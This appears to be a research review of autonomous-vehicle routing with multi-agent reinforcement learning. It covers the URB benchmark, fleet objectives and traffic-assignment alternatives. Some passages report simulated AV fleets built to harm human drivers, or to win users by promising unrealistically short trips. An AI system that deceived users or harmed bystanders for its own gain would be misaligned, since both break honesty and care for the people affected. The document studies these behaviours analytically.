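Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, analyse general road networks in which human drivers adapt to autonomous vehicles (AVs). The human drivers in their model adapt perfectly, and each minimises their own travel time. Each AV minimises everyone's total travel time, so it chooses its route based on both its own travel time and the delay it adds for others.

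When the delay on every road grows with the same power of traffic, they prove that total travel time at equilibrium has a single value, even if humans and AVs can trade places. They then derive conditions for three outcomes:

- The total never rises if the network is a chain of junctions in which drivers choose only among parallel roads from one junction to the next.
- The total stays the same if all routes take equally long on empty roads. Humans and AVs then rank the routes identically, however complicated the network is.
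- The total rises for small numbers of AVs if the AVs move to a slow route that no human uses and their sacrifice exceeds what the humans gain after rearranging themselves.

Their example of a rise has five routes, including a bypass that takes at least 18.3 time units. Before the AVs arrive, every driver needs about 13.9. The first AVs take the bypass because this would save the other drivers more time than the AVs would lose. If 2% of drivers did so and the rest kept their routes, total travel time would fall by about half a percent. But the human drivers redistribute themselves among the other routes, which cancels the whole gain and leaves the total slightly higher than before.

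The rise in this example is tiny, at most about 0.1% when calculated from the published travel-time formulas, and it peaks when about 5% of vehicles are AVs. With different travel times on the bypass, the total falls as the share of AVs grows, with flat stretches like the one below 20 AVs in the 100-driver example. The result matters more as a warning about method, because a reward that works when human drivers keep their routes can be counterproductive once they change them.

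Yi and Wei also prove that a central controller reaches the same equilibria as AVs that choose separately, if delays rise at a constant or increasing rate. AVs that learn may still fail to reach an equilibrium.

### Who gains from a coordinated fleet

Jamróz and colleagues simulated day by day how human drivers react to autonomous vehicles. A thousand human drivers chose between two routes for 200 days. A centrally controlled fleet then replaced some of them, and the remaining humans kept learning from experience for another 200 days. Each morning the fleet predicted how many humans would take each route and calculated the best split of its own vehicles, rather than learning by trial and error.

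The fleet pursued one of five goals. A "selfish" fleet here minimised the total travel time of its own vehicles, like the collaborative fleet in the earlier example.

| Fleet's goal | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish: its own vehicles' time | AVs gain, humans lose | Both gain, humans more |
| Social: everyone's time | AVs lose, humans gain | Both gain if the fleet is very large |
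| Altruistic: humans' time | AVs lose, humans gain | Humans gain, at a very high cost to AVs |
| Malicious: harm humans | AVs gain, humans lose | Swings between routes, everyone slower |
| Disruptive: harm humans at limited cost | AVs gain, humans lose | Swings between routes, everyone slower |

The short version of the study by Jamróz and colleagues reports a tipping point for the selfish fleet at about 25% of vehicles, with moderate congestion and moderate variation in human preferences.

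Suppose the humans in the 100-driver example are logit drivers with θ = 0.2. Before the AVs arrive, route A takes 23 minutes and the average trip takes 24. A fleet of ten AVs can reliably send all its vehicles on A, while humans often choose B. The AVs gain by using space on A that human error used to leave empty. After the humans have adjusted, the AVs' trips take 23.3 minutes, while the average human trip has risen from 24.0 to 24.3.

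A large fleet has to consider the congestion it causes. Suppose it has 40 vehicles and the 60 humans always take the faster route. The fleet does best by putting ten AVs on A and 30 on B. Before the switch, everyone needed 26 minutes. Now the humans all take A and need 24, while the AVs average 25.5, so both groups gain, but the humans gain more. If there were only ten AVs and the humans still always took the faster route, nobody would gain or lose. This fits the simulations, in which humans with less random preferences were harder to exploit.

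The result also depends on congestion. On nearly empty roads, the selfish fleet gained while human drivers lost, and their losses increased as the fleet grew. In heavy congestion, the two groups chose much the same routes, and a driver's group made little difference.

Large malicious and disruptive fleets benefit from the humans' slow learning. They can change routes from one day to the next, while a human with α = 0.2 needs several trips to notice, so the fleet can keep traffic from settling. *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, shows that the resulting distribution of travel times has two peaks.

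The group expects stronger effects in real cities, where networks are more complex and people less consistent. That is uncertain because the simulated fleet has two advantages that a real one would lack: exact information about how traffic affects travel time on both routes, and human drivers who never see a traffic app. Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge both points in the short version.

### Six objectives in Csömör

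Akman and colleagues combined learning AVs with learning humans on the street layout of Csömör. The AVs, about a third of the drivers, joined after 1,000 days and trained for 3,000 days while the humans did not adapt. Both groups then learned for another 2,000 days. The researchers repeated the experiment with six reward functions for the AVs. Competitive AVs, for example, were rewarded for short trips of their own and long trips for humans, while the reward for social AVs gave equal weight to their own travel time and everyone's.

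The following figures compare the last 100 days with the last 100 days before the switch. Positive numbers mean shorter trips.

| AVs' objective | AV trips | Human trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4.57% | −0.70% | 0.96% |
| Collaborative | 4.28% | −0.71% | 0.86% |
| Competitive | 4.59% | −0.75% | 0.93% |
| Social | 4.21% | −0.66% | 0.87% |
| Altruistic | −23.06% | 0.27% | −7.06% |
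| Malicious | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The first four objectives led to nearly the same outcome, and with three runs each, the differences between them are probably noise. In all four cases the AVs filled the best routes. On one of the four origin-destination pairs, a few more humans ended up on the slowest of three routes.

The altruistic AVs were rewarded for reducing the average travel time of all traffic around their departure, but they made it 7% worse, probably because a single AV has so little influence on it. The malicious AVs succeeded in harming humans, and did so more effectively after the humans had started to react. Some took a long route with priority at a junction, which delayed the humans who had to yield.

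The AVs' gain of 4% to 5% may come as much from how the humans are simulated as from reinforcement learning. On the same origin and destination, the three routes take 1.4, 2.1 and 3.2 minutes on empty roads. If the model measures time in minutes, a logit driver with θ = 0.5 would take the slowest route on 19% of days. Any vehicle that always took a good route would have a shorter average travel time than such drivers.

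The final phase also gave the AVs little chance to respond to the humans. The AVs explored by choosing routes at random, at a rate that began at 99% and shrank by 0.2% a day. By the time the humans resumed learning, the rate was about 0.24%, and each AV averaged about one random choice over the remaining 2,000 days. An AV could notice that its usual route had become slower, but it would rarely discover that another had become faster. A fairer test of mutual adaptation would raise the exploration rate when the humans resume learning, and would also report travel times from just before that point.

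### Random switching on two routes

Psarou and colleagues also let humans change routes in the small network with the yield sign, where ten AVs learn among 12 human drivers. With IPPO, the average trip lengthened from 57.4 to 70.1 seconds, while QMIX's result improved slightly. At first sight, human adaptation seems to explain why IPPO, one of the two algorithms that had worked, did so much worse.

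But the humans in these runs adapt by each switching routes with a probability of 10% per day, whatever the AVs do. If a switch lasts for one day, at least one of the 12 humans is on the longer route on 72% of days. If it lasts until the next switch, the humans drift towards about six on each route. Cars on the longer route have priority at the junction, so in either case the switching delays everyone on the short route, even if all ten AVs choose perfectly.

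Noise alone could therefore explain much or all of the increase. It would also fit the result for QMIX, which had not settled on the short route and so had less room to worsen. A simple control would keep the ten AVs on the short route and let only the humans switch at random. If the average came out near 70 seconds, the increase would not be due to the route choices of IPPO's AVs. Without this control, the runs show that learning is harder among unpredictable humans, which is a different problem from learning among humans who respond to the AVs.

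Human drivers who adapted their routes could cause worse problems in this network. If delays caused by exploring AVs drove some humans off the short route, that route would get worse for the drivers still on it, and everyone might end up in the slower equilibrium on the longer route. This cannot happen when the humans' route choices are fixed.

### Drivers who can join the fleet

Humans can also adapt by letting autonomous vehicles drive them. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) models 200 drivers who decide each day whether to choose their own route or let one of up to two fleets choose it. The fleets charge nothing and earn money in proportion to their number of users. Each of two identical routes takes 5 × [1 + (q/100)²] minutes when q cars use it, so an even split gives everyone a ten-minute trip.

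Most people in the model dislike time in an AV less than time at the wheel. On average, a minute in an AV feels like 0.7 minutes of driving, but for about 12% of drivers this factor is above 1 for a given fleet. These drivers will not join the fleet under an even split, but the fleet can attract them by making independent driving worse.

To do this, the fleet sends unequal numbers of cars down the two roads and chooses at random each day which road is crowded. Suppose 80 cars take one road and 120 take the other, and the trips last 8.2 and 12.2 minutes. An independent driver who cannot tell which road is crowded averages 10.2 minutes. The fleet puts a reluctant member, for whom a minute in the fleet feels like 1.2, on the fast road, and a member for whom it feels like 0.8 on the slow road. Each trip then feels like about 9.8 minutes, so both members prefer the fleet to driving themselves,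 even though the average trip has grown from 10 to 10.6 minutes.

In simulations with one fleet, randomising in this way won the fleet a larger market share than aiming for the system optimum. With two fleets the results were mixed, though a fleet that kept aiming for the optimum could not keep up with a rival that randomised. Average travel times rose and varied widely. An earlier paper, Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling's *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos in our cities* (2025), describes the same dilemma for independent drivers, who must either join a fleet or face very uncertain routes.

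The fleets also profited from promising unrealistically short trips. Drivers in the model lower their trust in a fleet whenever a trip takes longer than promised. The advantage of false promises soon faded for a fleet that aimed for the optimum but lasted for the randomising fleets, perhaps because their new members had a poor alternative to return to.

This strategy depends on independent drivers not knowing which road is fast today. In the model, they judge routes by averages over the past one to nine days, so a live traffic map could remove much of the fleet's advantage. The fleets know every driver's attitude exactly. A first test in SUMO, with 150 vehicles and two roads with stop signs, again gave a randomising fleet the larger share, but it kept the same assumptions about what drivers and fleets know.

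Jamróz and colleagues propose paying fleets partly for short travel times across the whole system. When the payment weighted market share and travel time about equally, the fleet that aimed for the optimum became competitive, and fleets no longer benefited from randomising.

### Why fixed humans leave the obstacle unmeasured

The main URB runs freeze the human drivers' behavior. In Csömör, Akman and colleagues did this to imitate a company that trains its AVs offline before releasing them. But a score from such a run measures only how well the AVs respond to one fixed pattern of traffic. It leaves out any difficulty that adapting humans add.

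The error can be large for the fleet as well as the city. In the 100-driver example, a collaborative fleet of 40 that trains with human routes held fixed learns to put 16 AVs on route A, for an expected average saving of 1.3 minutes a trip. If the 12 humans on B then move to A, the saving shrinks to 0.3 minutes, and retraining the fleet could raise it to only 0.5.

Switching human learning back on may not reveal the problem. Under the experience-only rule without random terms, the 12 humans on B keep having 26-minute trips and never find out that A has become faster, so they would stay on B and the experiment would suggest that humans don't react. With random choices or a traffic app, the same people would move within days. The result of an adaptation experiment therefore depends heavily on the part of the human model that researchers know least about.

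Psarou and colleagues consider existing models of human routing too inaccurate and expect people to adapt to AVs unpredictably. The laboratory results support a weaker version of that claim. Individuals were hard to predict, but the number of people on each road stayed close to equilibrium on average, and that number is most of the information a fleet needs.

Traffic counts alone are not enough to calibrate a model of human drivers. A count of about 65 cars on route A could come from logit drivers with θ = 0.2 or from habitual drivers with an indifference band of three minutes. The logit drivers would respond to any change in travel time, and the habitual drivers only to a large one. Records of the same drivers over many days could distinguish the two groups, since logit drivers keep changing routes and habitual drivers keep to the same one.

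Researchers could estimate α from how quickly such people respond after a road closes or reopens, and estimate the width of the band from the smallest saving that makes them switch. Logs from navigation apps would show what drivers knew when they chose a route. None of these data would show how people respond to a fleet that is also responding to them. To study that, experimenters could repeat the laboratory game with learning algorithms in place of some of the 18 players, and compare the humans' choices with those made in the all-human game.

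## Results on real street networks

On a real street network, the obstacles described so far occur together. The broadest test, URB, includes 28 networks from Île-de-France, the region around Paris, and one from Ingolstadt. Akman and colleagues ran their main experiment on three of these networks, Saint-Arnoult, Provins and Ingolstadt. They conclude in the conference abstract that MARL algorithms "rarely outperformed humans" despite long and costly training. Seventeen months after the first version of that paper, the same research group published a study in which AVs did outperform humans in two of those three towns.

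### URB's scores

In each town, 40% of the drivers switched to AVs. An algorithm wins a run if its AVs' trips over the 100 test days are shorter on average than all drivers' trips were before the switch.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Akman and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each algorithm. Even so, only one of the 12 combinations of algorithm and town beat the human baseline. QMIX's AVs in Saint-Arnoult averaged 3.12 minutes, compared with 3.15 for the baseline. No algorithm beat the baseline in Provins or Ingolstadt.

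The winning margin of 1.8 seconds is too small to mean much. Choosing the best of three runs favours the algorithm. The baseline also covers all 222 drivers instead of the 89 or so the AVs replaced. If trips in Saint-Arnoult have a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, the average for 89 randomly chosen drivers would typically differ from the average for all 222 by about seven seconds. Whether the AVs beat the baseline could therefore depend on which drivers switched.

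The conference version appears to average five runs instead. A summary of that version of Akman and colleagues' paper gives these average trip times in minutes for all vehicles, human drivers included:

| How the AVs choose | Saint-Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AVs (human baseline) | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Fastest route on empty roads | 3.15 | 2.67 | 4.11 |
| IPPO | 3.28 | 2.90 | 4.37 |
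| MAPPO | 3.35 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| IQL | 3.36 | 2.91 | 4.41 |
| QMIX | 3.24 | 2.94 | 4.47 |
| At random | 3.38 | 2.93 | 4.40 |

According to the same summary, QMIX won 80% of its runs (four out of five) in Saint-Arnoult, and the other three algorithms won none there. In their conference slides, *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues likewise describe QMIX as beating humans only in Saint-Arnoult, "though not consistently".

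Human drivers lost time even with QMIX in Saint-Arnoult, where the average trip for all vehicles rose from 3.15 to 3.24 minutes. If the AVs needed 3.12 minutes, as in the best early run, the human drivers needed about 3.32, which is 5% longer than before the switch. The slides also report lower average speeds and more kilometres driven, so besides moving delays from one group to another, the AVs were sending some vehicles on longer routes without making the roads faster.

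### A fixed rule that beats the learners

AVs following the fixed rule in the table's second row had shorter trips in every town than AVs using any of the four learning algorithms. The average trip across all vehicles was also shorter than the human baseline by 4.6% in Provins and 2.4% in Ingolstadt, and matched it in Saint-Arnoult.

The random baseline helps show how little the AVs learned. In Ingolstadt, the average trip takes 4.40 minutes when the AVs choose routes at random and 4.11 when they follow the fixed rule. IPPO, the best learner there, reached 4.37, closing about a tenth of that gap. It closed a similar share of the gap in Provins. QMIX did worse than random choice in both towns, but in Saint-Arnoult it closed about 60% of the gap.

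Congestion alone cannot explain these results, because AVs that follow the rule drive on the same streets among the same human drivers. If anything, congestion should make the rule perform worse, because it sends vehicles to the same fast roads however full they are. In the 100-driver example, all 40 AVs following the rule would take route A and do as much harm as the malicious fleet.

The rule shortened the average trip in Provins and Ingolstadt, which suggests that congestion there is fairly light, at least during the half hour that URB simulates. It also suggests that the human drivers had not reached a user equilibrium. At equilibrium, no AV could have shortened its trip if it alone had switched routes, so the average could have fallen only if the AVs happened to relieve busy streets. Some simulated drivers had probably abandoned a good route after a few slow trips and never tried it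 again.

Human adaptation cannot explain the results either, because the humans in URB keep their routes fixed while the AVs train. Noise in a team reward also cannot explain the results for IPPO and IQL, whose AVs were rewarded only for their own travel time.

The difference between good and bad routes was also large enough to detect. If the human drivers' trips took equally long under the fixed rule and under random choice, the 0.29-minute difference in the Ingolstadt average would come entirely from the AVs. Since AVs make up 40% of the traffic, each would save about 44 seconds by following the rule. The same calculation gives 39 seconds in Provins and 35 in Saint-Arnoult. The true savings are smaller if random choice also slowed the humans down.

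Suppose an AV's travel time on any one route has a standard deviation of 20 seconds. After driving each of its four routes ten times, which takes only 40 days, the AV would know the difference in average travel time between two routes to within about nine seconds. It might confuse the best route with a close second, but it would rarely settle on one that was 40 seconds slower. Other AVs exploring at the same time would add some variation, though most of them drive on other streets.

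This makes the algorithms and their settings the most likely cause of the failure. Checking how often each AV takes its most-used route in the test phase could narrow down the cause. If IPPO's AVs still spread their trips almost evenly over four routes, they had not learned to prefer any. If each AV kept to one route but that route was often slow, it had chosen too early or from outdated evidence. These two problems need different remedies, and average travel time does not distinguish between them.

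The human drivers also learn, but by a much simpler method than the AVs. In Ingolstadt, 1,035 human drivers started learning at the same time and reached an average travel time of 4.21 minutes within 200 days. About 414 AVs with neural networks then trained for 30 times as long, among humans who no longer changed their routes, and the average travel time rose. Hundreds of drivers can therefore learn successfully at the same time in this setting, at least when each has only a few numbers to adjust. The humans may also have had an advantage if they began with sensible expectations about each route.

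The slides mention further tests in Saint-Arnoult with different levels of demand and with less information for the AVs, but give no figures. Higher demand should hurt the fixed rule first. If the test with less information changed nothing else, it would directly measure the value of observations, which the group's other studies do not.

### A better result in October 2026

Psarou and colleagues (October 2026) used REINFORCE to train selfish AVs on the street networks of Ingolstadt and Provins. In Ingolstadt, the AVs' trips were 3.74% shorter than those of the drivers they replaced, while the remaining human drivers' trips became 1.66% longer. Both changes are several times their standard deviations, so neither is likely to be due to chance in a single training run.

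The average travel time for all vehicles also fell slightly, so only part of the AVs' gain came at the expense of human drivers. Selfish AVs also saved time while human drivers' trips took longer in Provins and at every share of AVs that Psarou and colleagues tried.

The two studies use the same city, the same number of drivers and the same simulator, but they differ in many other ways:

| | URB | October 2026 study |
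|---|---|---|
| Days of human learning | 200 | 300 |
| Human drivers after the switch | Same route every day | Route drawn from fixed probabilities |
| Selfish algorithms | IPPO, IQL | REINFORCE |
| Training days | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| What an AV observes | Routes of earlier vehicles | Estimated time for each route, and its own trip details |
| Comparison for the AVs | All drivers before the switch | The drivers they replaced |
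| Selfish AVs in Ingolstadt | Slower than the baseline | 3.74% faster |

URB compares the AVs' average travel time with that of all drivers before the switch, so it can misjudge AVs whose trips are unusually long or short. Suppose that the drivers who will switch need 3.9 minutes on average and the other 60% need 4.4, which makes the overall average 4.2. If the AVs then need 4.1 minutes, they do better by URB's measure, even though they take 5% longer on average than the drivers they replaced. The October study avoids this problem. But the problem cannot explain the reversal, because the average for all vehicles in Ingolstadt also changed in opposite directions, rising by 3.8% with IPPO in URB and falling by 0.5% with REINFORCE.

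Human drivers who choose routes partly at random are easier for an AV to beat. Among the logit drivers with θ = 0.2 in the 100-driver example, a single AV saves about 4% just by always taking route A. In URB, Akman and colleagues switched off the random part of human choice, which removes this gain.

The gain shrinks as more AVs compete for it. If 40 of the 100 drivers became selfish AVs and the other 60 kept their habits, all 40 AVs would take route A and need 25.8 minutes, longer than before the switch. In Ingolstadt, where trips are spread over the whole city, more of the gain could remain. This may well explain part of the 3.74%.

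However, URB's AVs also had room to improve. The fixed rule cut the average travel time for all vehicles in Ingolstadt by 0.10 minutes. If the AVs received all of that benefit, their own trips became about 15 seconds, or 6%, shorter. URB's learners missed a gain at least comparable to the one REINFORCE achieved in the later study, so an easier baseline cannot be the whole explanation. Something about the learning must also have differed.

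The AVs in the October study had two thirds more days to learn. According to the conference paper's summary, Akman and colleagues also trained QMIX for 20,000 days, but the gains shrank over time and results on the larger networks were still poor. Extra training time therefore does not solve QMIX's problems, but it might have helped IPPO, whose policies change more gradually.

Travel-time estimates probably don't explain why the AVs gained in Provins, even though an estimate for each route seems much more useful than a list of earlier choices. Drivers' trips there differ so much that hardly any AV could receive an estimate from real trips. However, the software has to replace a missing estimate with some number. If it uses the travel time on empty roads, the estimates may still explain the gains, because the AVs received the fixed rule ready-made and only had to learn to follow it.

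REINFORCE lacks many of the features that help other algorithms handle long sequences of moves, but an AV that makes one choice a day has little need for them. The use of old data cannot be the main difference, because IPPO also learns only from recent days and it failed in URB. The remaining possible explanations are the learning rate, the size of the neural networks and the amount of exploration, which Psarou and colleagues did not compare across the two set-ups.

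Training IPPO under the October study's conditions and REINFORCE under URB's would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the rest of the design. The October study also did not include a run with the fixed rule, so although its AVs did better than the people they replaced, they may have done no better than vehicles that ignore traffic.

### Other runs in Ingolstadt

In the RouteRL paper, Akman and colleagues described smaller experiments with 100 drivers each. Twenty drivers became selfish AVs in part of Ingolstadt, and 40 became malicious AVs in part of Cologne. The AVs arrived earlier than the human drivers with every kind of AV behaviour the researchers tested.

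This comparison is between AVs and the remaining human drivers on the same days. AVs can have shorter travel times because they have become faster, because they have slowed the humans down, or because their trips were shorter to begin with. In the example above, the AVs take 4.1 minutes and the other drivers 4.4, even though the AVs have lost time. The result is compatible with both URB and the October study, so it does not help decide between them.

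The 2026 version of the position paper adds larger networks, including Ingolstadt, where the AVs did not converge to the optimum. Psarou and colleagues also warn in the abstract that a higher share of AVs may slow the whole network.

Failure to reach the optimum is less informative in Ingolstadt than on the two-route network, where researchers could simulate all 1,024 joint actions and find the best one. Ingolstadt has 10²⁴⁹ joint actions, so nobody knows which is best or can tell how close a fleet is to it. Researchers can still check whether a fleet does worse than an alternative they have also simulated, such as the human baseline or the fixed rule. URB's learners failed this easier test, and the AVs in the October study passed the part of it that Psarou and colleagues ran.

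The warning about the whole network also fits URB better than it fits the later study, in which selfish AVs at a 40% share slightly shortened average travel times.

### Whether MARL is the wrong tool

If a fixed rule beats four learning algorithms, a traffic engineer might object that nobody should use MARL for this task. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) discuss this objection in their position paper and include the Frank–Wolfe algorithm among the alternatives to MARL.

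Frank–Wolfe finds a user equilibrium by minimising

Z = Σₑ ∫₀^{xₑ} ℓₑ(s) ds,

where xₑ is the number of cars on road e and ℓₑ(s) is the delay when s cars use it. This is the continuous version of Rosenthal's potential. In the 100-driver example, the algorithm works like this:

1. It starts with empty roads. Route A takes 10 minutes and B takes 26, so it assigns all 100 cars to A.
2. It recalculates the times. A now takes 30 minutes, so the best reply would be to assign all cars to B.
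3. It looks for the mixture of these two assignments with the lowest Z, which is 80% of the first and 20% of the second.
4. It recalculates again. With 80 cars on A, both routes take 26 minutes, so it stops.

To find the system optimum, the algorithm uses marginal costs in place of travel times. Route A then counts as 10 + 2x/5 minutes, and the same steps lead to 40 cars on A. A real network needs many more rounds, but no car has to drive during them, and each round consists mainly of shortest-path searches, which computers do quickly.

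The fixed rule that outperformed URB's learners is the first step of Frank–Wolfe, a standard planning method. Traffic engineers call this step all-or-nothing assignment.

The method's weakness is that it requires a delay formula for every road and the number of trips between each origin and destination in advance, including trips by human drivers. It also requires the delay on a road to depend only on the traffic on that road. This is not true at a yield sign, and Z may not exist there. The standard version also assumes steady traffic, but in URB demand changes over half an hour and trips last three or four minutes.

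Psarou objects that Frank–Wolfe computes only flows. This hardly matters when 80 of 100 identical drivers should take route A, because a planner can pick any 80. In Provins, however, nearly every driver has a different trip, and the algorithm might assign 0.4 of a car to one route and 0.6 to another. Rounding these numbers can produce a poor result on narrow streets, though probably not a worse one than choosing at random.

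Planners can also replace the formulas with a simulator. They simulate a day, record the travel times, move some vehicles to faster routes and repeat. Gawron proposed his learning rule in 1998 to compute an equilibrium in a traffic simulation. The 200 days of human learning in URB are therefore close to a simulation-based assignment, and the human baseline is roughly what that method achieves. The AVs have to beat this baseline, which is harder than beating real commuters, who don't systematically optimise their routes.

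Bandit methods such as UCB lie between planning and MARL.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route on empty roads | The map and normal speeds | One fixed route per vehicle |
| Frank–Wolfe | A delay formula for each road, and everyone's trips | The share of traffic on each route |
| Assignment by simulation | An accurate simulator, and everyone's trips | One route per vehicle, or a probability for each |
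| Bandit learner | The vehicle's own past travel times | A preferred route per vehicle |
| Independent MARL | The vehicle's own past travel times and daily observations | A rule that can react to the day's traffic |

Independent MARL has an advantage over a bandit only when there is something to react to. In URB, human drivers take the same routes every day and demand never changes, so the ability to react helps little, and the AVs have to train much larger neural networks to acquire it. The engineer's objection is therefore largely right for URB as it stands. It is weaker for streets where accidents, rain and football matches change the traffic, and where no company knows everyone's trips. Even there, MARL would have to compete with navigation software that recalculates routes from live traffic data.

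The objection also affects the position paper's warning about city traffic, which assumes that AV companies will use MARL. If older methods give better routes at lower cost, companies have less reason to use it. The warning would then apply mainly to better algorithms than those in URB, such as the one behind the selfish fleet of October 2026, which saved its own passengers time but slowed everyone else.

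### Tests by other groups

URB's networks and code are public, but no group outside Kraków appears to have published a rerun of its experiments. The Stanford AIMS Lab includes URB in a database of benchmark results, which makes the existing scores easier to find and compare but adds no new experiment. The database's URB table covers ten methods and two test items, with 55% of the cells filled.

An outside group could start with the UCB bandit, for which URB has no published score. Simulating 500 days in Ingolstadt would probably take little more than four hours, as URB's run with the fixed rule did. If 414 vehicles that each keep four averages came close to the fixed rule, the poor scores would be due to the four algorithms rather than to route choice. If the bandits also failed, there would be a much stronger case that the scores are poor because hundreds of vehicles are learning at once.
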